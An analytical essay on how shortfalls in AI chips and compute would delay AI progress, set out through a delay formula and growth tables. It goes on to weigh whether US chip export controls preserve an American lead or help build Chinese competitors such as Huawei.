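The latest measured growth rate is a little higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the compute used to train leading language models growing by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six.

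| Yearly growth in compute | Delay from losing half | Delay from losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 4.5 times | 5.5 months | 18 months |
| 4 times | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 30 months |

Faster growth shortens the delay because the developer needs less time to regain what it lost.

The formula also works when chip supply stops completely. If planned compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that gets no new chips for a year ends up with a fifth of the compute it planned, a delay of exactly one year. If replacing Taiwan's foundries took three years and nothing made up for the lost supply, the delay would be about three years.

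### What could slow growth before 2030

Fivefold growth will be hard to sustain because chip supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers have made training runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029, when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer usually does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and losing half of it would mean a delay of six and a half months.

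The leading laboratories have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. They can continue for a while because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably still goes to other users. But a laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold doubles its share every year, so it would go from 10% to 80% in three years. After that, its growth would depend on how many chips the world makes, and losing half of them would delay it by nine months.

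*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that by 2030 there would be enough power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations and enough chips for one of about 9 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If training compute grows fivefold a year from there, it would reach the power limit in early 2029 and the chip limit about a year later. The estimates of both limits are more than two years old and have wide ranges.

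Plans for the largest sites also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of only about 2.2 times a year, so to keep up the old pace, developers will probably have to train a single model across several sites. Because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, most of the sites that will be available in 2028 are already under way.

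**Memory.** TrendForce forecasts that the supply of HBM and server DRAM will grow by 27% in 2027, which is much slower than the growth in computing power. If chips sold in 2027 had 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold in 2026, they would have only about half as much memory per unit of computing power. Chip designers have already been reducing the ratio of memory to computing power. Rubin has almost nine times the H200's TPP but only about twice its memory. If the shortage lasts until 2030, as SK Hynix predicts, it may therefore limit how many customers a large model can serve before it limits training.

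Financing looks less likely to run out first. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's loans and concluded that money was unlikely to be the near-term limit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $35 billion chip financing as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028.

On its dashboard, Epoch AI describes the main trends as likely to continue through 2030. In an article on lead times, however, it expects growth to slow soon, because bigger projects take longer to finish and investors want to see returns before they pay for the next one. Slower growth seems more likely for the end of the decade, given how far training has outgrown chip sales.

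*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system can complete half of the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper bases its slowdown on OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that the company's compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, a time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

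The dates are probably too late, because they extend a trend that ended in 2025 and Anthropic, at least, has since sped up. But slower growth should produce a growing delay, and that delay is much worse than anything in the table of one-time losses.

### How better algorithms change the answer

The formula assumes that progress depends only on compute. Better algorithms and data also let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this improvement at about 3.5 times a year. If compute also grows fivefold each year, a developer's effective compute grows 17.5 times a year. A shortfall that halved compute but didn't affect research on algorithms would then cause a delay of 2.9 months instead of 5.2.

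But researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are limited by compute alone, and that new ideas get harder to find. In their model, a developer that permanently loses half of its compute starts out 2.9 months behind, and the delay grows to 5.2 months because running fewer experiments slows its algorithmic progress. At that point it has the training compute and the algorithms it would have had 5.2 months earlier without the loss, so the original formula is right again.

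One part of the model, the link between training compute and ability, was tested on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so the differences between them should come mostly from compute. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. This supports the link, but it doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that compute is the only limit on research.

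The 3.5 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change almost tenfold under different statistical assumptions, and that much of the progress may come from better data. Some improvements also help only large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, seemed to offer little in 2019 tests on small models, but Epoch AI describes it as crucial to later, larger ones. A laboratory with too little compute might overlook such an idea, or find it and gain almost nothing.

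### How far compute limits AI research

The best recent evidence comes from METR, the research organisation that devised the time-horizon measure. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

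If AI can speed up research this much without extra chips, a hardware shortfall should delay progress less than the formula implies. The estimate is rough, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

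Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a laboratory also uses compute to generate data, run experiments and train models it never releases. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as only the last step in that process. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

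The argument uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Doubling the labour, human or AI, raises the speed of research by 46%, doubling the compute raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. A laboratory that lost half of its research compute but none of its labour would work 27% more slowly, and one that lost 90% would work about 65% more slowly.

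With these exponents in Whitfill and colleagues' calculation, losing half of all compute delays AI progress by about four months, provided that labour grows as fast as compute and the shortfall doesn't affect labour. The second condition is becoming less realistic because AI agents, which run on the same chips, do more of the research each year. If the shortfall also reduces labour, the delay could be closer to five months.

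The exponents are also hard to verify. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace compute with labour, and got opposite answers depending on how they accounted for the growing size of experiments. A reasonable range for the delay to a developer that loses half its compute is therefore three to five months, as long as growth stays near fivefold.

### Moving chips from customers to training

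A developer can protect its research by serving fewer customers. Suppose it uses 70% of its compute for research and training and 30% for customers, roughly Anthropic's split by cost in the first half of 2026. If it loses a fifth of its chips, it can keep all of its research going by cutting the compute for customers from 30% of the original total to 10%. The next model would be on time, but the developer would lose two-thirds of the capacity that earns money.

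If the laboratory lost half of its chips and gave all of the remaining 50 units to research, it would still have only 71% of the 70 units it needed. By the formula, the delay would be two and a half months instead of five. The laboratory would also have no revenue from customers while still owing payments for the chips. A rich parent such as Google could afford this for longer than an independent laboratory.

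Outsiders can't see a company shift compute from one use to another unless the company reports it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee that work. A shortage that first led to slower service or higher prices might not delay training at all.

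### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can postpone training even when it has the chips. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Amodei said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces this passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

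In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

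If chips arrived six weeks late, two or three days would be a poor estimate of the delay to research, because researchers would also lack those chips for experiments. The gap between six weeks and three days shows that the start date of one training run is weak evidence of the pace of research.

Competition further reduces the effect on the field. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic was on track to reach some ability one month before its nearest rival, then slipped by six weeks. The rival would get there first, and the ability would arrive one month late instead of six weeks. If Anthropic had already been behind, the field would not be delayed at all. A memory shortage or a halt at TSMC is different because it affects the rivals too.

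Lifland expects a larger effect from a rule that applies to every new model. Amodei proposed a waiting period that would bar a company from using a much more capable model for AI research during its first 60 to 90 days. If this began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later in the group's model, and the automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. Even the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. The waiting period has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it slows every round of research, and each round depends on the last.

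### Why robots respond differently

A developer can copy a trained language model to any suitable server. A robot maker can copy its software just as easily, but somebody has to build each robot that runs it. A company that makes the same number of robots every month takes longer to make up a shortfall than a developer whose compute grows fivefold each year.

Suppose a company builds 100 robots a month and needs 3,000 to staff its customers' warehouses. Building them takes 30 months. If a shortage of reducers permanently halves its output, building them takes 60 months, a delay of two and a half years. By comparison, a model developer that loses half of its compute is delayed by about five months.

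A shortage of robots also delays the software, because fewer robots make fewer recordings for training. If every robot records from the month it is built, the company has 45,000 robot-months of recordings after 30 months. If it builds robots at half the rate, it needs about 42 months to collect as many, so the software is about a year late. This delay is shorter than the delay in building the robots because the early robots keep recording.

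The same effect makes a temporary stop less harmful. If the company ran out of magnets after a year and built nothing for six months, its first 1,200 robots would keep working. It would deliver its 3,000th robot six months late but reach 45,000 robot-months only three and a half months late. An import ban that took existing robots out of use would delay the software more than a ban on new robots.

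A robot developer needs accelerators to train on simulations or on recordings of people doing the same tasks, so it can face a chip shortage and a parts shortage at the same time. Extra accelerators can make up for some of the robots missing from training, but not for those that customers have ordered.

The assumption of constant output in this example is pessimistic, because the robot industry as a whole is growing quickly. If humanoid shipments in the second half of 2026 match the lowest count for the first half, the year's total will be about 2.5 times Omdia's total for 2025. At that growth rate, losing half of the industry's output would cause a delay of about nine months.

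## Whether chip controls preserve a lead or build a competitor

A developer that loses half of its computing power falls roughly three to five months behind. American chip controls are meant to keep every Chinese developer in a worse position than that. Supporters say the controls protect an American lead in AI, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang says they give Huawei a market, but the two sides often mean different things by a lead.

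### Three kinds of lead

A country can lead in AI by having the best model, the most computing power, or the widest use across its economy. The best model matters most for research and for finding flaws in software. Total computing power limits how many experiments a country's laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve. Wide use produces most of the economic gain, so a country with the second-best model could gain more than the country with the best one if its factories and offices adopted AI sooner.

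Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Its survey of large AI computing clusters dates from May 2025 and covered only a small part of the world's total. Data on use come from Microsoft, which estimated the share of working-age people who used AI tools in the second half of 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics, which counted new factory robots in 2024.

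| Kind of lead | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Average lag since 2023 | Leads | 7 months behind |
| Total computing power | Share of surveyed clusters | About 75% | About 15% |
| Use by people | Working-age people using AI | 28% | 16% |
| Use in industry | Factory robots installed in a year | 34,200 | 295,000 |

The figures for how many people use AI are the least reliable. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, which is more than a third of the population and over twice the share that Microsoft found. Microsoft has limited data on Chinese apps, and the agency may count people who tried a chatbot once. The number of factory robots is also a rough measure of AI use, since many robots use little AI, but China's lead there is too large to be explained by counting errors.

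Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. That is about 1.3 million accelerators, assuming $40 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt and two kilowatts per chip. If they were all Blackwells, they would have about four times the computing power that Huawei planned to produce in all of 2026. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

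So the United States is far ahead in computing power and modestly ahead in models, and it is behind in putting robots to work. Chip controls act directly on computing power alone. The case for them needs four premises:

1. More computing power produces better models.
2. Controls leave China with less computing power, even after counting every substitute.
3. The reduction lasts longer than China needs to replace the chips.
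4. The lead is worth more than the sales that American companies lose.

### Computing power and model quality

DeepSeek's V3 is the usual counterexample to the first premise. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster that was small by American standards, and its results were close to those of much more expensive models.

In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's V3 matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly what the normal fall in training costs would predict. He also argued that a developer that learns to train more cheaply usually spends the saving on a better model. If that is right, efficient methods make each chip more valuable and losing access to chips more damaging.

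If Chinese developers had a fifth as much computing power as their American rivals, as the cluster survey suggests, and training compute grew fivefold a year, the delay formula would put them 12 months behind. The measured lag averages seven months. The comparison is crude, because national totals are a poor substitute for the computing power each laboratory uses for training, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up some, though not all, of the shortfall in other ways.

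One of those ways may be distillation, which is a stronger objection than efficiency because it lets a Chinese developer benefit from American chips without importing any. The better the American model, the more the developer can gain by distilling it. But distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead, and it doesn't add computing power for serving customers.

The first premise therefore holds, but a large advantage in chips produces only a modest lead in time. The formula gives a delay of about 17 months even if controls removed 90% of a developer's computing power.

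### What China has left after every substitute

Chinese developers can replace the missing chips with Huawei's, with rented or smuggled ones, or with older Nvidia models that both governments allow. Estimating how much of the gap these fill requires guessing what China would have bought without controls. The only widely quoted figure is Huang's. He said on a 2025 earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was closed to American industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

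At $80,000 per chip, the price implied by the gigawatt figures, $50 billion a year would buy 625,000 Blackwells, which have as much computing power as about 1.6 million H200s. Huawei's planned output for 2026 is equivalent to roughly 810,000 H200s. The servers that SemiAnalysis traced through trade statistics would add the equivalent of about 560,000 more if they all held Blackwells. Together, these two sources would replace nearly nine-tenths of the computing power that $50 billion would buy.

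That result is fragile. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and if Chinese demand had doubled too, the same substitutes would cover less than half of that demand. Huawei would also have made many of its chips without any controls, so counting them all as replacements overstates how well China has coped. Leaving Cambricon's chips and rented data centres out of the sum has the opposite effect.

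Prices are better evidence than these counts. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier. Buyers would not pay that if they had good substitutes, so the shortage is hard to dispute. But part of the price covers the smugglers' risk, and Beijing caused part of the shortage by holding up imports that Washington had approved.

Whether it gets worse depends on enforcement. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the November 2026 rule on rented data centres would help protect America's lead (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A rule about data centres is less effective against smuggling. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, where a buyer needs no export licence to take delivery.

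Nvidia will now require customers to run software that tracks the location of its products, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026). Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony on December 3 that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). If the tracking works, China will lose much of its supply of smuggled chips.

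### How soon China can replace the chips

Huang mainly objects to the third premise. He argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry, and that customers Nvidia can't serve buy from Huawei instead. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's position that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

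Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, quantifies Huang's worry with a scenario in which Chinese companies ship about 9 million accelerators a year by 2030. IDC counted roughly 1.6 million in 2025, so shipments would have to grow by about 41% a year.

That would be an impressive industry, but it would not soon match Nvidia. If the computing power of each Chinese chip also doubled every year, the total computing power of China's output would grow 2.8-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for AI chips worldwide. If all Chinese chipmakers together produce twice as much computing power as Huawei, Nvidia now produces about eight times as much as they do, and at those growth rates they would need some 17 years to catch up. If the computing power of their output quadrupled every year instead, they would need four and a half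 years.

China could replace particular chips much sooner. Huawei's Ascend 960 should roughly equal the H200, and the company has moved it up from late 2027 to around the start of that year. Once Huawei can make the 960 in volume, withholding the H200 will achieve little, and the controls' effect will depend on Nvidia's newer chips staying well ahead.

A protected market helps a company that lacks customers, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Its output depends on memory, yields and chipmaking machines. More orders can pay for research and more factories, but Huawei still can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML is not allowed to sell it. Huang's objection is therefore much stronger against controls on chips alone than against Amodei's combination of chip and equipment controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the case for the equipment controls in June,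 telling senators that America's lead "is not irreversible".

Beijing's conduct also weakens the claim that Washington created Huawei's market. Chinese officials have limited purchases of Nvidia's chips, so lifting the American controls would not bring back all of Nvidia's Chinese customers. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, eight years before the first controls, so Huang could not easily blame them for Beijing's distrust of American suppliers.

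*Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes experts who agree with Huang that tighter curbs will speed up Chinese alternatives. It would be odd for Beijing to object so strongly if that were the main effect. The limited H200 approvals suggest that officials hold a more mixed view.

Huang's argument is strongest on software. When Chinese engineers spend years writing for Huawei's CANN instead of Nvidia's CUDA, they find CANN's faults and build the tools that later users need. Even if China makes too few of Huawei's chips today, the software for them can be good by the time it makes enough.

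In a statement to House lawmakers two days before the Senate hearing, Huang compared AI to 5G, the mobile-phone standard in which Huawei became a leading global supplier (given in Chinese in 杨, 2026, *黄仁勋：公司遵守美国出口管制，Megaspeed 未向中国转运芯片*). He argued that if other countries build on American chips, American models and software gain customers there, and Washington gets more say over who receives the best technology. The comparison could fit by the end of the decade, but it does not yet, because Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to export, whereas it is now reserving its AI chips for buyers at home.

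### What the lead costs

China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, H200 shipments there were negligible. In November, after Huang had resigned and before he returned, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the chip to China.

By one simple estimate, Nvidia would have sold another $12.5 billion a quarter if it had won the whole of Huang's $50 billion market. By another, it would have sold about $17 billion more a quarter if China had kept its 13% share while the rest of the business grew. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, $12.5 billion in sales would produce about $9.4 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the company's entire operating expenses of $9.2 billion, including research.

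Huang is right that this money could pay for a great deal of research. But Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, three times its operating expenses, so a lack of money isn't limiting its research. Both estimates also assume that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. In a shortage, a chip for a customer in Shanghai uses memory and packaging that another customer is waiting for. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast just after the November rule was published.

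Chip controls would cost Nvidia more if demand elsewhere fell, because it would then have spare chips and no Chinese buyers for them. The American suppliers in the New York Fed's study have already borne this kind of cost, because they could not replace the Chinese customers they lost.

How much the lead is worth depends partly on values. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Amodei gave another reason to preserve the lead in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that keeping chips from autocracies would give democracies time to build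 powerful AI more carefully. That benefit exists only if American companies use the time to be careful, and it shrinks if the lead is only a few months.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia wants customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that might otherwise go to them. They also agree more than their public argument suggests. Huang told the senators that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He accepts limits on the newest chips, so the practical dispute is over older ones like the H200. They disagree about whether selling those chips to Chinese developers makes the developers dependent on American suppliers or just better equipped.

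### What each side should expect by 2028

The two sides make different predictions, although neither has published a full set. The thresholds in this table are a judgement about what would count as clear evidence.

| What to watch in 2028 | If controls preserve a lead | If controls build a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | A year or more behind | Three months behind or less |
| Chips used for training | Leading Chinese developers still need Nvidia's | Most train their best language models on Chinese chips |
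| Huawei's output | Under 5% of Nvidia's computing power | Over 20% |
| Huawei's exports | Few, because Chinese buyers take nearly everything | Large data centres in several other countries |
| Price of Nvidia servers in China | Far above the price elsewhere | Close to the price elsewhere |

The gap between American and Chinese models is one of the weaker tests of chip controls, though it gets the most attention. It could shrink because of distillation, with no change in Chinese chipmaking, or widen because AI is speeding up research in American laboratories. Exports of Chinese chips are more informative, because a Malaysian or Saudi buyer that can choose between Nvidia and Huawei has no duty to support Chinese industry, and outsiders can see what it installs.

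Late 2026 looks much more like the middle column, apart from the seven-month gap between models. Both sides could still be right at different times. Controls might keep Chinese developers short of chips until 2028 while the high prices pay for factories that make Huawei a serious exporter in 2032.

### Which companies gain from scarcity and licensing

The same shortages and rules also affect competition among companies outside China. Nvidia's sales only partly fit the expectation that the largest buyers gain because they can reserve memory and factory slots years ahead. Figures from secwatch.observer show $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue from hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year, so the hyperscale share fell from about 69% to 56%.

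Nvidia has a reason to spread its chips among cloud companies, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators while a company like CoreWeave depends on Nvidia's. A newcomer can therefore get scarce chips if Nvidia wants it to exist, and Nvidia may help finance it. This makes the cloud market less concentrated but gives Nvidia more influence over who competes in it. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, so it will own a place where developers choose models as well as the chips that run them.

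Long contracts favour established developers while supply is tight, because a start-up that can't promise billions of dollars has to pay the higher short-term price for capacity. The advantage reverses in a glut. If a developer has reserved capacity at $1 a unit and the market price falls to 60 cents, a newcomer with no contracts can buy the same capacity for 40% less.

Licensing has a more lasting effect because it depends on where a company is headquartered. As Morrison Foerster notes, the new country requirements in the November 2026 rule exempt qualifying American-owned buyers, so they mainly affect local operators in Asia.

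Suppose an American cloud company and a Singaporean one have each spent $400 million on a building and its power supply in Johor, and both want to serve Malaysian banks. The American company can install its chips at once. If the Singaporean company has to wait six months for a licence, it pays $20 million in interest at 10% a year. Losing the banks would cost it more, and they have little reason to wait six months for computing they need now.

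The local operator also loses more than an American company does when Chinese tenants leave. American companies also need a licence for large rentals to Chinese customers, but they can replace those customers without a country licence for the new chips. A local operator may need US permission both to keep its Chinese tenants and to get the chips to serve new ones.

Some operators will probably respond by providing the land and electricity for chips owned by an American company. Others could sell themselves to an American parent. Either would keep the data centres busy but move the more profitable part of the business abroad. The rule is less than three weeks old, so there are no figures yet on how many operators will do either, and generous licensing could make both unnecessary.

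Compliance has a large fixed cost, which big companies can bear more easily. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. If checking customers and owners costs $2 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for an operator with annual revenue of $100 million, and 0.02% for one with $10 billion.

Chip start-ups face a similar problem at the foundry. Foundries can make chips for designers on a BIS-approved list, which includes Nvidia, AMD and Google, without first proving that each design is not a restricted accelerator. Start-ups that aren't on the list don't have this advantage, and the November rule made their position worse, especially in countries that need a licence.

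Licensing favours large companies in China as well. A young Chinese laboratory that isn't among the ten firms approved to buy H200s has to rent from one of them, buy Huawei's chips or pay the smugglers' price.
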